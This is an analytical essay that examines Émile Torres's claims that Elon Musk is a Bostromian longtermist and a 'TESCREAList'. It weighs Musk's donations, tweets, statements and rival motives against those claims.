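# Émile P. Torres's portrayal of Elon Musk as a longtermist and "TESCREAList"

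## Longtermism, Torres and Musk before 2022

Émile P. Torres is a philosopher who writes about human extinction and a prominent critic of longtermism, a moral philosophy concerned with the far future. Since April 2022 Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, has argued in magazine essays that longtermism underlies Elon Musk's plans for space, population, brain implants and AI. Musk heads the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. In 2023 Torres grouped longtermism with other beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL and counted Musk among the believers. Longtermism and most of Musk's dealings with its institutions predate these essays.

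The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" in 2017 for the claim that having a good effect on the long-run future is "a key moral priority of our time" (Steele 2022, *Longtermism*). The name caught on within effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Strong longtermism is the more demanding view that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions. Its Oxford defenders, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, have written that one can often begin by ignoring an action's effects over the first hundred or even thousand years, and consider them only to break ties. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a critical essay on MacAskill's work, distinguishes the two views by whether they make the long-run future "a" key priority or "the" key priority.

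Total utilitarianism is the theory that we should maximise total well-being, including by adding happy lives. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. People often combine these ideas, but none entails another. Someone can fear extinction because it would kill everyone now alive, yet see no value in creating extra people and have no wish to upload their mind to a computer.

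### "Astronomical Waste"

The argument that most closely connects longtermism, Torres and Musk comes from *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). The paper predates the word "longtermism" by fourteen years, and Musk retweeted it in 2022. It notes that stars are already giving off energy that nobody uses, and tries to estimate how many lives that energy could support.

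He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and puts it at 10^13 stars. An advanced civilisation, he supposes, could draw enough computing power from each star for 10^42 operations per second. A human brain needs about 10^17 operations per second or fewer, and simulating a person's surroundings adds little. So:

10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second ÷ 10^17 operations per second per person = 10^38 people

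Bostrom treats this as 10^38 possible lives lost for every century by which humanity delays settling the supercluster, in effect assuming that each simulated person lives about a hundred years. A century has roughly 3.16 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom gives as about 10^29.

Bostrom gives a second calculation for readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay would lose over ten trillion possible lives. He also mentions another author's far higher estimate of 10^46 lives per century, but sets it aside because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the wasted energy, which no known technology comes close to doing. The exact numbers don't matter much to him because his argument only requires them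 to be huge.

The paper's argument so far implies that bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity, but Bostrom then considers the chance that settlement never happens. A delay loses only the years it lasts, whereas extinction loses the whole future. If that future lasts a billion years of roughly equal value, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of the total, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of existential risk. Because galaxies last for several billion years, the break-even delay is longer, and Bostrom writes that a one-point reduction in risk would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Since the delays that people can cause or prevent last only years or decades, he concludes that utilitarians should put safety before speed, and he sums up their duty as "Minimize existential risk!"

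That ordering matters when people cite the paper to support developing rockets or AI quickly. By Bostrom's reasoning, a project's speed hardly matters compared with its effect on the odds of survival.

Bostrom derives these conclusions for utilitarians but does not adopt utilitarianism himself; the sentence that ranks existential risk above everything else begins "For standard utilitarians". He thinks any view that adds up welfare across people without discounting future welfare will also count empty galaxies as an enormous loss. He separately considers the "person-affecting" view, which holds that our duties are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway. Someone who holds this view has a stronger reason to hurry than a total utilitarian does, because people alive today can enjoy a settled cosmos only if life-extending technology arrives before they die.

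### Torres's change of mind

Torres initially supported these ideas. They defended the general outlook in a 2017 book and held a visiting position for several months at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In 2021 they criticized longtermism in two essays, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in Current Affairs and *Against longtermism* in Aeon. Torres also criticized the longtermist community, reporting that three colleagues had withdrawn from joint work under pressure from longtermists after Torres self-published a short critique.

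The main charge was that longtermism makes the suffering of actual people look negligible. In *Against longtermism*, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres described a hypothetical climate disaster that cuts the human population by three quarters for two thousand years, and wrote that, viewed across trillions of years, this would matter about as much as a stubbed toe at age two matters to a man of ninety.

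Torres built much of the case from longtermists' calculations. Greaves and MacAskill had argued that even if there will be only 10^14 people in the future, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives. The multiplication is correct, since one millionth of a percentage point is 10^-8, and 10^-8 of 10^14 is a million. Torres restated it as a choice between two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that very slightly raises the chance that the 10^14 will exist. Someone who accepts the calculation would have to toss a coin to choose. Most people would not toss a coin, and Torres took that as a reason to reject the theory.

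Torres worried more about what such sums might be used to justify in politics. They drew on a scenario by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, in which the head of the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. With 10^14 lives at stake, that chance represents 100 million expected deaths, more than the population of Germany, and a president who trusted the arithmetic might order a nuclear strike on the whole country. The scenario is weaker than it looks, since a nuclear strike would create existential risks of its own and a competent longtermist would count them. Häggström generally spoke well of longtermism, but he feared that leaders would take the sum literally and leave out those other risks, which careful calculations by philosophers would not prevent.

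Longtermists replied the same year that Torres had quoted selectively and had mistaken one version of longtermism for the whole. The complaint about selective quotation is justified. The Current Affairs and Aeon essays both quote Bostrom's line about "priority number one, two, three, and four" without the opening words that restrict it to standard utilitarians. Torres also quoted Bostrom's description of a collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but left out the next sentence, where Bostrom suggests that in practice we should perhaps regard both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad.

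Longtermists argued that climate change can be terrible without being an existential risk, and that they were asking where the next dollar would do the most good, given how much governments and donors already spend on the climate. They also denied that humanity's "potential" has a fixed meaning. Torres had broken it down into transhumanism, expansion into space and something close to total utilitarianism. They replied that many longtermists accept none of these and simply want to leave later generations free to choose.

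Torres answered that the target had always been the view Bostrom set out, whoever held it, and that total utilitarianism gave the argument its force. This reply has some merit, because the figure of 10^38 lives measures a loss only if it is bad for a possible happy person never to exist. But a person may want to prevent extinction, or give money for that purpose, without having any opinion about those possible people. Calling a donor a longtermist of Bostrom's kind therefore requires evidence about his reasons as well as the causes he supports.

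### Musk's gifts and advisory seats

Musk is a minor figure in the 2021 essays, mentioned as one of several billionaires with longtermist connections. The Current Affairs essay described him as an admirer of Bostrom and a large donor. It also cited an interview from that year in which Musk said he was less concerned about present levels of carbon dioxide than about accelerating emissions and "non-linear climate change". Torres guessed that he meant a runaway greenhouse effect, the one climate outcome that longtermists would class as existential. However, many people who have never read Bostrom also worry about climate tipping points.

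Other links are better documented. In 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of machines more capable than people. In January 2015 he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had helped found the year before. The money was for an open competition for AI research grants. In a statement reproduced in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Musk explained that he made the gift because leading AI researchers were saying that safety was important and he agreed with them. He spoke of keeping AI "beneficial for humanity" and did not mention future populations or settling galaxies.

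According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the first round awarded $7.1 million to 37 teams. Part of that came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, which recommended $1,186,000 for the round. FLI had originally planned to award about $6 million. Musk's $10 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution total about $11.2 million, which, after the $7.1 million in awards, leaves roughly the $4 million that FLI said it still had for later work.

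The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a research centre on AI strategy with Bostrom as its lead investigator. In 2021 Torres described this sum as a donation from Musk, made through FLI, to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. The recipients' own announcements show that this description overstates both Musk's contribution and Oxford's share. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) describes a grant of £1 million, about $1.5 million at the time, made jointly to FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and credits both Open Philanthropy and Musk with the funding. CSER's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) agrees on both points.

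Neither announcement gives the split between the two universities, so FHI's exact share of Musk's money is unknown. Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of the first round. If its money was spread evenly over the grants, Musk's part of the $1.5 million was about $1.25 million, including whatever went to Cambridge. At most about an eighth of the $10 million would therefore have reached Bostrom's institute through this grant.

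The grant also does not show that Musk singled Bostrom out. FLI used sixteen reviewers to sift about 300 applications. The winners included groups that Torres would later treat as part of the TESCREAL world: $250,000 was for work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $119,670 for a project at the Centre for Effective Altruism and $111,757 for training at the Center for Applied Rationality. But most of the money went to university researchers, and a donor with no interest in the far future could have funded nearly all of the grants. Stuart Russell at Berkeley received the largest project grant, $342,727 for work on aligning machines with human values. Other teams studied autonomous weapons, the effects of AI on the economy and systems that can explain their own decisions.

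Musk also joined the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which welcomed him in an undated notice that mentions his warnings about advanced AI. He must have joined by mid-January 2015, because the centre's report of his gift, *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015), already calls him an advisor. He had a similar role at FLI, and Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* still listed him among its advisers in March 2022, a month before Torres began writing about him at length. By then FLI no longer depended on his money. The programmer Vitalik Buterin had made a large, unconditional donation in 2021, and the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page names Buterin as its largest donor "by far".

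## 2022: the Salon essays and Musk's tweet about MacAskill's book

In late April 2022 Musk agreed to buy Twitter for about $44 billion. In *Elon Musk, Twitter and the future*, published in the online magazine Salon on 30 April, Torres proposed longtermism as Musk's real motive and complained that almost nobody in the popular press had identified it.

Torres began by noting that Musk's brother had told Time magazine that empathy was not Musk's gift, yet Musk insisted that SpaceX, Tesla and his other companies were philanthropy. Torres thought that only longtermism could reconcile the two. Bostrom had estimated elsewhere that 10^58 people might one day live in computer simulations. By longtermist reasoning, someone who slightly improves those people's prospects does more good than someone who feeds the hungry today. Torres also compared the price of Twitter with the $6.6 billion that Musk had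 talked of giving, but had not given, to feed more than 40 million people close to famine.

Torres then attributed Musk's other projects and concerns to the same motive. In this account, Mars is a stepping stone to the rest of the universe, and Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, would start the next stage of human evolution. Musk worries about climate change because a runaway version could kill everyone before they settled space, and about falling birth rates because Mars will need settlers. Torres wrote that Musk's decisions "make perfect sense" through the lens of longtermism. Torres also called him an egomaniac who wants power, and qualified the diagnosis with "so far as I can tell".

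On 17 July Torres made a narrower claim in *How Elon Musk sees the future* (2022), also in Salon, that Musk's conduct makes most sense if he is a "Bostromian longtermist", someone who accepts the cosmic form of longtermism that Torres draws from Bostrom. By then Musk had retweeted *Astronomical Waste* and told a TED interviewer that his driving philosophy was to expand "the scope and scale of consciousness", both biological and digital. Torres wrote that Musk, "just like Bostrom", wanted fast settlement of space and brain implants, and feared less gifted people having too many children and dangerous superintelligent machines.

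In both essays, Torres infers Musk's beliefs from what best explains the evidence. The argument is that Musk praises certain texts and behaves as a believer in them would, and that no other account explains his behaviour as well, so he probably believes them. Biographers routinely reason this way. But the argument depends on comparing this explanation with others, and Torres mentions free speech and egotism without working out how much either would explain.

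Torres also matches Musk's conduct to longtermism too easily. In April, Torres treated the bid for Twitter as a longtermist act. By mid-July, Musk was trying to get out of the deal, but Torres still listed the bid among the actions shaped by Musk's worldview, without asking whether a longtermist would have abandoned it. If concern for the far future can justify both buying a company and abandoning the purchase, neither choice is strong evidence that Musk is thinking of the far future.

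Mars is a better test, because Bostrom's argument has a definite implication for it. Bostrom's paper puts safety far above speed, so someone who follows it should hurry to Mars only if a colony would improve humanity's chances of survival. Musk thinks it would. Torres cited the political theorist Daniel Deudney, who argues that colonies on Mars could lead to catastrophic wars between planets. If Deudney is right, Musk has misjudged the risk. He could still be a longtermist, but Torres could not treat Musk's haste as a direct application of Bostrom's paper.

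### "A close match for my philosophy"

On 2 August 2022 Musk (2022) shared MacAskill's announcement of his book *What We Owe the Future* and added, "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy." The announcement described the book as a case for longtermism, which MacAskill defined, as he usually does, in a mild form that treats the long-run future as "a key moral priority".

Musk's tweet is the best single piece of evidence for Torres's portrayal. Torres had called Musk a longtermist in April and July without any such statement to rely on, and Musk then more or less agreed. He tweeted two weeks before the book's US publication on 16 August, so he may have read an advance copy or been reacting to the announcement.

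A person can accept MacAskill's sentence while rejecting total utilitarianism, having no interest in simulated people and giving equal priority to the poor. Musk's phrase "close match" also falls short of full agreement. The tweet therefore supports the claim that Musk is a longtermist in MacAskill's broad sense, but adds very little to the case that he is a Bostromian one.

Torres cited Musk's tweet in a third Salon essay, *Understanding 'longtermism'*, published on 20 August 2022. The opening paragraph lists the tweet, along with a New Yorker profile of MacAskill and a Time cover story, as a place where readers might have seen the word "longtermism". Torres then treated the tweet as a sign of influence, writing that longtermists had the ear of billionaires like Musk. Most of the essay is about the people around longtermism, and near the end Torres suggested that knowing about this community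 helps readers understand why Musk is a fan.

The essay defines longtermism differently from the announcement Musk shared. Torres calls it a "quasi-religious worldview" that makes it one of our most important duties to ensure that as many digital people as possible come to exist. Musk had not endorsed that. Torres argued, however, that MacAskill's retreat from "the" key priority to "a" key priority still left him with disturbing conclusions, including that we should leave some fossil fuels in the ground partly because survivors of a collapse may need them to industrialise again. If Musk had read the book and meant to endorse all of it, he was endorsing more than one mild sentence, but the tweet doesn't settle whether he had.

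### The retweet and the birth rate

The evidence for Bostrom's influence depends heavily on Musk's retweet of 24 May. The tweet he shared, written by someone else, described *Astronomical Waste* as "Likely the most important paper ever written". Accounts of the retweet often get the source of those words wrong. Torres attributed them to "the original tweet", but a 2025 feature in the Deccan Herald reported that Musk had reposted a link to the paper "with this line", and many readers will have taken the line to be his.

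Torres admitted that a retweet need not be an endorsement, but argued that this one looked like one because Musk had already recommended *Superintelligence*. That argument is partly reasonable. People rarely share a twenty-year-old philosophy paper by accident, and Musk presumably found it interesting or agreed with some of it. But by the end of the July essay, Torres wrote that Musk seemed to have endorsed an ethical framework in which genocide hardly matters. A retweet is too little evidence for that claim, especially since Bostrom derived his ranking of priorities for utilitarians without adopting utilitarianism himself.

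Musk's own words are more informative about his views than the retweet. He has said that he wants to "preserve the light of consciousness" by extending life to other planets. That requires only that some civilisation survives, so someone could want it without caring whether the galaxy holds a billion people or 10^38. His aim of expanding the "scope and scale" of consciousness, including digital minds, is closer to Bostrom's view. However, Musk told TED that he wanted this expansion in order to understand the universe and learn which questions to ask about it. A total utilitarian wants more minds because their lives would be happy, and Musk does not mention happiness in the passage that Torres quoted.

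The July essay is weakest on population. Musk had tweeted that the world should worry far more about population collapse, and that if there weren't enough people for Earth there wouldn't be enough for Mars. On 24 May he added that the richer people are, the fewer children they have, and joked that with eight of his own he was doing his part. Torres connected these remarks to the old eugenic fear that "less desirable people" might outbreed "more desirable people". Torres conceded in brackets that Musk had not used those phrases, but still wrote a few pages later that Musk "seems to be concerned" about the less intellectually gifted having too many children.

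Musk did not say in the tweets that anyone has too many children. Getting from the rich having few children to the unintelligent having too many requires assuming that Musk treats wealth as a measure of intelligence, and Torres offered no evidence that he does. His population tweets started an argument among technology enthusiasts, and the proposals in Vice's coverage of it were artificial wombs and better welfare, which are ways to increase births in any group.

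Better evidence was available in a 2015 biography, in which Musk told the journalist Ashlee Vance that it would probably be bad if each generation of smart people had fewer children, though he denied thinking that only smart people should have them. This resembles the concern about "dysgenic pressures" in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which suggested that humanity might evolve to be more fertile and less clever. As Vice noted in an article on his early writings, Bostrom added that the trend might not hold, or that genetic engineering might let parents have more intelligent children. Torres quoted the point about engineering but wrote that we should worry "just as much" about dysgenic pressures as about nuclear war, which does not follow from both dangers appearing on one list.

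The Musk Foundation has also reportedly given $10 million to the University of Texas at Austin for population research. A gift of that size suggests that Musk is sincerely concerned about population decline, but it doesn't show that he cares which groups are shrinking.

Musk's tweets about population are closer to MacAskill's views than to Bostrom's. In the August essay, Torres reported MacAskill's argument that longtermists should fear underpopulation more than overpopulation, because fewer people means slower technological progress. The tweets fit that argument well, and it doesn't depend on a theory about which parents are desirable. Torres presented the argument as a fault in MacAskill's book, but it was also a stronger link to Musk than the eugenic one.

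### Dates and rival motives

In 2001, Musk gave $5,000 to the Mars Society, which campaigns for settling the planet, and he founded SpaceX the following year. Bostrom published *Astronomical Waste* in 2003, and MacAskill coined "longtermism" in 2017. Bostrom's paper on existential risks appeared in 2002, but there is no sign that Musk had read it when he started the company. Musk's initial interest in Mars therefore probably did not come from Bostrom.

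Bostrom told the Deccan Herald that Musk was "not a follower of any one particular school of thought" and preferred to reach his own conclusions.

Torres can answer that a belief may sustain a project or change its direction without having started it. The objection from dates also doesn't apply to Neuralink, which dates from 2016, two years after Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, or to the later bid for Twitter. Torres can also cite a 2017 email that came out in the litigation over Musk's pay at Tesla. In it, Musk told a company lawyer that he wanted the extra money so that he could put as much as possible toward "minimizing existential risk" by spending it on Mars. "This is kinda crazy, but it is true," he wrote. The wording is strikingly close to Bostrom's maxim, and Musk was not addressing the public. However, he was justifying an enormous pay package, which gave him reason to describe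 his motives favorably.

This answer saves part of Torres's case by giving up the idea that longtermism produced Musk's vision. It leaves the more modest idea that longtermism supplied a vocabulary and perhaps some extra conviction. Musk's phrase "close match for my philosophy" also suggests that MacAskill's book fit opinions he already held.

Those opinions may well have come from science fiction. Eleven days before Torres's first essay, the Harvard historian Jill Lepore traced much of Musk's vision to the genre in an interview carried in Michigan Public's *How a love of sci-fi drives Elon Musk* (2022). The fear of being stuck on one planet is also older than Bostrom's career. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The goodness of being multi-planetary* discusses an Economist editorial which pointed out that Arthur C. Clarke was giving science-fiction readers this sort of warning in the 1950s. Musk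 has also named Douglas Adams, the comic novelist who wrote *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, as his favourite philosopher. He credits Adams with the idea that the universe is the answer and we have to work out the questions, then immediately talks about expanding the scope and scale of consciousness. Torres quoted an almost identical passage in July as a clue to a worldview shaped by Bostrom.

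Torres could reply that science fiction and longtermism are not really competing influences. Someone may get the dream from novels as a boy and later find in philosophy a reason to think it is his duty. One source need not exclude the other, but this reply again makes Bostrom less important than the July essay did.

Another possible explanation for Musk's behavior is profit. In August 2022 the technology critic Paris Marx wrote in TIME that the futures Musk sells "were designed to meet business needs", and described how SpaceX's ambitions had harmed a Texan town and a nearby wildlife reserve. Profit explains much of how Musk runs and promotes his companies. It explains less well why he started a rocket company in 2002, when he had many safer ways to get richer. This is probably Torres's best argument against the view that Musk is motivated only by profit.

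Another possible motive is glory. Robert Zubrin, the engineer who started the Mars Society, told the Deccan Herald that Musk was a Homeric hero, striving for great deeds that would bring eternal fame. Torres had already partly accepted this in April, when they suggested that Musk hoped future people would remember him as the greatest benefactor in history. Someone who wants that kind of fame has a reason to describe his work as saving humanity, whether or not he has any view about population ethics.

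How Musk divides his money might help separate these motives. He has said he intends about half of it for problems on Earth and half for a self-sustaining city on Mars, so that life of all species continues if a meteor or a world war destroys us. The Mars half fits longtermism and science fiction equally well, but the Earth half fits poorly with strong longtermism, which holds that present problems should rarely matter enough to compete with the far future.

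Musk's later explanation for buying Twitter was closer to Torres's account than his statements in 2022 had been. After taking over the company, he wrote that it had been eroding civilisation, and that "If civilization collapses before Mars becomes self-sustaining, then nothing else matters." This is almost exactly the reason Torres had proposed, but it is weak evidence of why Musk made the offer, because he gave it after an expensive and widely criticised purchase.

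### MacAskill's messages and the first reactions

Musk and MacAskill had been in contact before the August tweet. In late March 2022, MacAskill texted Musk about Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a leading donor to effective altruism, who was interested in a joint purchase of Twitter. The messages became public in September through the lawsuit over Musk's deal to buy the company. According to Fortune (2022), Musk first responded by asking whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money". MacAskill put Bankman-Fried's fortune at about $24 billion and said he could easily contribute $1 billion to $3 billion, and possibly as much as $15 billion with outside financing, to which Musk replied, "That's a start."

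Musk then asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried. "Very much so!" MacAskill answered, and described him as very dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well. Fortune reported this as a love that the two billionaires shared, but MacAskill was describing only Bankman-Fried. He evidently expected this dedication to count in Bankman-Fried's favour with Musk, which is some evidence that longtermists thought Musk cared about the long-term future. Musk's own questions were about the money and whether he could trust Bankman-Fried. The messages also show that Musk knew MacAskill before he praised the book, so the praise may have been partly a kindness to an acquaintance.

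FTX collapsed that November, and MacAskill had to explain why he had introduced Bankman-Fried to Musk. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) wrote that Bankman-Fried had seen Twitter as a good investment and that he had only wanted to let the two men talk. Some readers objected that vouching for someone goes well beyond that, and they were right. MacAskill also said he was in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half his wealth, which in 2022 meant more than $100 billion, and for a time it looked as if he might get serious about it. MacAskill was therefore courting a possible donor and did not yet regard Musk as a committed one.

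Torres's portrayal found a sympathetic audience among critics of the technology industry. Marx interviewed Torres for *The Dangerous Ideology of the Tech Elite*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us that presented longtermism as a way for billionaires to justify ignoring present crises while they accumulate wealth and pursue space colonies. In November, *Elon Musk's useful philosopher* (Marx, 2022) extended the criticism to MacAskill. Marx and Torres agree that longtermism serves Musk's interests, but the word "useful" in Marx's title suggests a different explanation from the one Torres gave in April. If Musk likes longtermism because it excuses what he was going to do anyway, then his interests explain his conduct, and longtermism mainly explains how he talks about it. Torres made both claims, observing that longtermism tells the wealthy "exactly what they want to hear", but did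 not say how much each explains.

Effective altruists disagreed about whether Musk was one of them. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, one user called him the movement's richest exponent and his purchase of Twitter a colossal waste, while another asked whether the movement should disown him and refuse his money. Users heavily downvoted both posts. A commenter on one of them replied that Musk had taken part in an EA conference and advised FLI, but that most people in the community wouldn't consider him an effective altruist. In the November thread *Why does Elon Musk suck so much at calibration?*, Jackson Wagner partly defended Musk, arguing that he had tried to build profitable companies as well as spend money on the most important causes. A reader also started a short discussion of Torres's August essay, saying that much of it was cherry-picked but that they wanted to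 see its criticisms put in their strongest form.

MacAskill has since somewhat distanced longtermism from Musk, who had called it a close match for his own philosophy. In an email that the Deccan Herald quoted in 2025, MacAskill wrote that longtermism "isn't about ignoring present-day suffering in favor of speculative futures", and that the best way to safeguard the future is to maintain international cooperation, not to dismantle the institutions behind it. Max Tegmark of FLI, who has known Musk for about a decade, was more favorable to Musk, saying that people could quibble with his methods and politics, but he makes money now and spends it on making the long-term future good.

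## 2023 and 2024: Musk as a "TESCREAList"

In 2023 Torres began to describe Musk as a member of a wider group that included longtermists. The group's name came from a paper Torres was writing with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's ethical AI team. They wanted to explain why companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Their explanation involved seven movements with long names, so Torres joined the initials into "TESCREAL". The word had appeared in the Financial Times by May 2023, eleven months before the paper came out. For a while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

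Torres set out the idea for general readers on 15 June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. They describe the seven movements roughly like this:

- Transhumanism, which Torres calls the "backbone" of the group, aims to turn people into superior "posthumans".
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, active in the late 1980s and early 1990s.
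- Singularitarianism expects runaway technological progress, perhaps from AI that improves itself, to help bring about a world of abundance.
- Cosmism, in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, adds uploaded minds, virtual worlds and eventually the engineering of space and time.
- Rationalism is the community that grew up around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and it tries to improve human reasoning.
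- Effective altruism is, in Torres's telling, what happened when Rationalists turned to ethics.
- Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, and Torres calls it the "galaxy brain" on top of the rest.

Torres treats these movements as one mostly for historical reasons. Each grew out of earlier ones, often through the same people. Bostrom, who later shaped longtermism, and Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, were both early Extropians. Torres compares the movements to suburbs that have spread until nobody can find the borders between them. They also share a hope that technology will let humanity escape death and fill the universe with happy beings. Torres argues that eugenics influenced them all through early transhumanists such as Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

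This history shows who influenced whom, but not what any particular person believes now. Musk founded none of the seven movements, so the argument for including him has to be based on his own statements and companies.

### The evidence about Musk

Some of that evidence was new. Torres cited Musk's warning that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" as a sign that people in TESCREAL circles think of AGI in religious terms, as either a god or a devil. Torres also noted that Musk had co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others. But Musk made the demon remark in October 2014, more than a year before OpenAI existed, and someone with no interest in a posthuman paradise could have said the same thing.

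Torres quoted Musk as saying that what matters is "maximizing cumulative civilizational net happiness over time". In 2022 Torres had relied on Musk's wish to expand consciousness, which Musk explained by curiosity about the universe. Here Musk talks about making a sum of happiness as large as possible. Doubling the number of equally happy people increases such a sum by as much as doubling everyone's happiness does. Taken literally, the remark is very close to total utilitarianism, and it supports Torres's reading of Musk better than Musk's retweet of "Astronomical Waste" does. But it is a single remark, which Torres quoted with some words left out, and people often talk about maximising happiness without having thought about whether to create more people.

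Torres had earlier credited the line about the paper's importance to the original tweet, but was less careful in 2023. In both the June 2023 essay and Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (2023), which presents Musk as an example of the movement's power, Torres wrote that Musk retweeted the paper "with the line." Most readers would conclude that Musk wrote it.

Academic writing on longtermism contains a similar slip. In *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, Kessler (2024) counts Musk among the technology leaders who use longtermist language and says he gave $10 million to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, but the money went to the Future of Life Institute.

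Gebru and Torres published their paper in the journal First Monday in April 2024. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they give Musk and Altman as examples of people who belong to several of the movements at once. They also list Musk with seven other current or former billionaires, including Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Sam Bankman-Fried, whom they describe as subscribing to the ideologies "and/or their techno-utopian vision". Gebru and Torres say these men have together put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL world. Musk's $10 million gift is a tiny fraction of that, so we can infer little about him from the total.

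Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views, so the fact that Musk started an AI company isn't by itself evidence that he holds them.

In the essays from 2021 and 2022, Torres mainly feared what a believer might sacrifice for the sake of the far future. In the paper, Gebru and Torres are more concerned with AI systems that companies already sell. They argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, that such systems use vast resources, and that talk of extinction helps their makers avoid responsibility for present harm. If they are right, a chatbot from Musk's company would be unsafe whether he built it to benefit trillions of future people or to make money.

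### Two definitions and seven letters

Early in the June 2023 Truthdig essay, Torres defines a TESCREAList as "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle". Much later Torres defines the term again, as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies", and names Musk as an example. The second definition is much broader. It would have covered Torres, who says they took part in the movement for a decade before turning against it, and it arguably still does. Other writers use the acronym differently. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper on the dispute between AI ethicists and researchers who work on controlling advanced AI, uses it for a set of overlapping communities.

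Going through the letters shows how much depends on the choice of definition.

| Ideology | Evidence about Musk | Does he endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Neuralink; talk of merging with AI | Yes |
| Extropianism | No known part in the movement | Not shown |
| Singularitarianism | Warnings about superintelligence; co-founding OpenAI | Probably |
| Cosmism | Plans to settle space; interest in digital minds | In part |
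| Rationalism | Reviewers gave some of his 2015 gift to two Rationalist groups | Not shown |
| Effective altruism | Took part in a conference; MacAskill courted him as a donor | Doubtful |
| Longtermism | "Close match" tweet; "net happiness" remark | Yes, at least in MacAskill's broad sense |

Of the TESCREAL ideologies, transhumanism is the easiest to attribute to Musk. Torres quotes Neuralink's ambition to merge "your brain with AI" and start the next stage of human evolution, which goes well beyond treating paralysis. Kessler cites a 2020 interview in which Musk spoke of people eventually becoming an "A.I. symbiosis thing".

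It is harder to say whether Musk is a singularitarian, because writers define the term differently. Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a June 2024 critique in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, describes singularitarianism as the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term. Musk plainly believes that. Torres's definition adds that this will help bring about utopia. Musk may doubt that part, since he has compared developing AI to summoning a demon, but he has also helped start AI companies, so he presumably thinks a good outcome is possible.

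Counting cosmism separately risks counting the same beliefs twice. Musk shares several of Goertzel's hopes but has no known connection to cosmists, and Brennan regards cosmism as nearly a synonym for Extropianism. Torres also calls Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism "just variations of transhumanism". If so, a single wish to merge with machines and settle space could count toward three or four letters of the acronym. The looser definition would then be very easy to meet, since almost any committed transhumanist is linked to at least one of the variations.

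Musk therefore easily meets the looser definition. He clearly endorses two of the seven ideologies and probably a third. "Most" requires four, which he reaches only if sharing some of the cosmists' hopes counts as endorsing cosmism.

This matters mainly because Torres uses "TESCREAList" in a warning, not just as a rough description of a social scene. If the goal is a paradise of astronomical value, Torres asks, "what exactly is off the table" for protecting it? That is a fair question for someone who believes that creating trillions of happy people outweighs almost everything else, but it has no force against someone who merely has links to two of the movements. Musk's remark about net happiness is therefore more relevant to the warning than the number of movements he is linked to.

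### The pause letter and xAI

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed it. On 9 March he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, which he announced in July.

Both acts fit Torres's account of the TESCREAL community. Torres puts "doomers" such as Yudkowsky, who expects AGI to kill everyone, at one end and "accelerationists" such as Andreessen at the other, with the Future of Life Institute among the moderates in between. In Torres's view, they all believe that advanced technology is the way to a magnificent future, but they disagree about whether AGI will deliver that future or destroy it.

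Even Brennan, who rejects most of Torres's argument, thinks this part is useful. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will be one of the most important technologies, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on nothing, but whose shared assumptions become clear when someone has to explain American politics to a medieval peasant.

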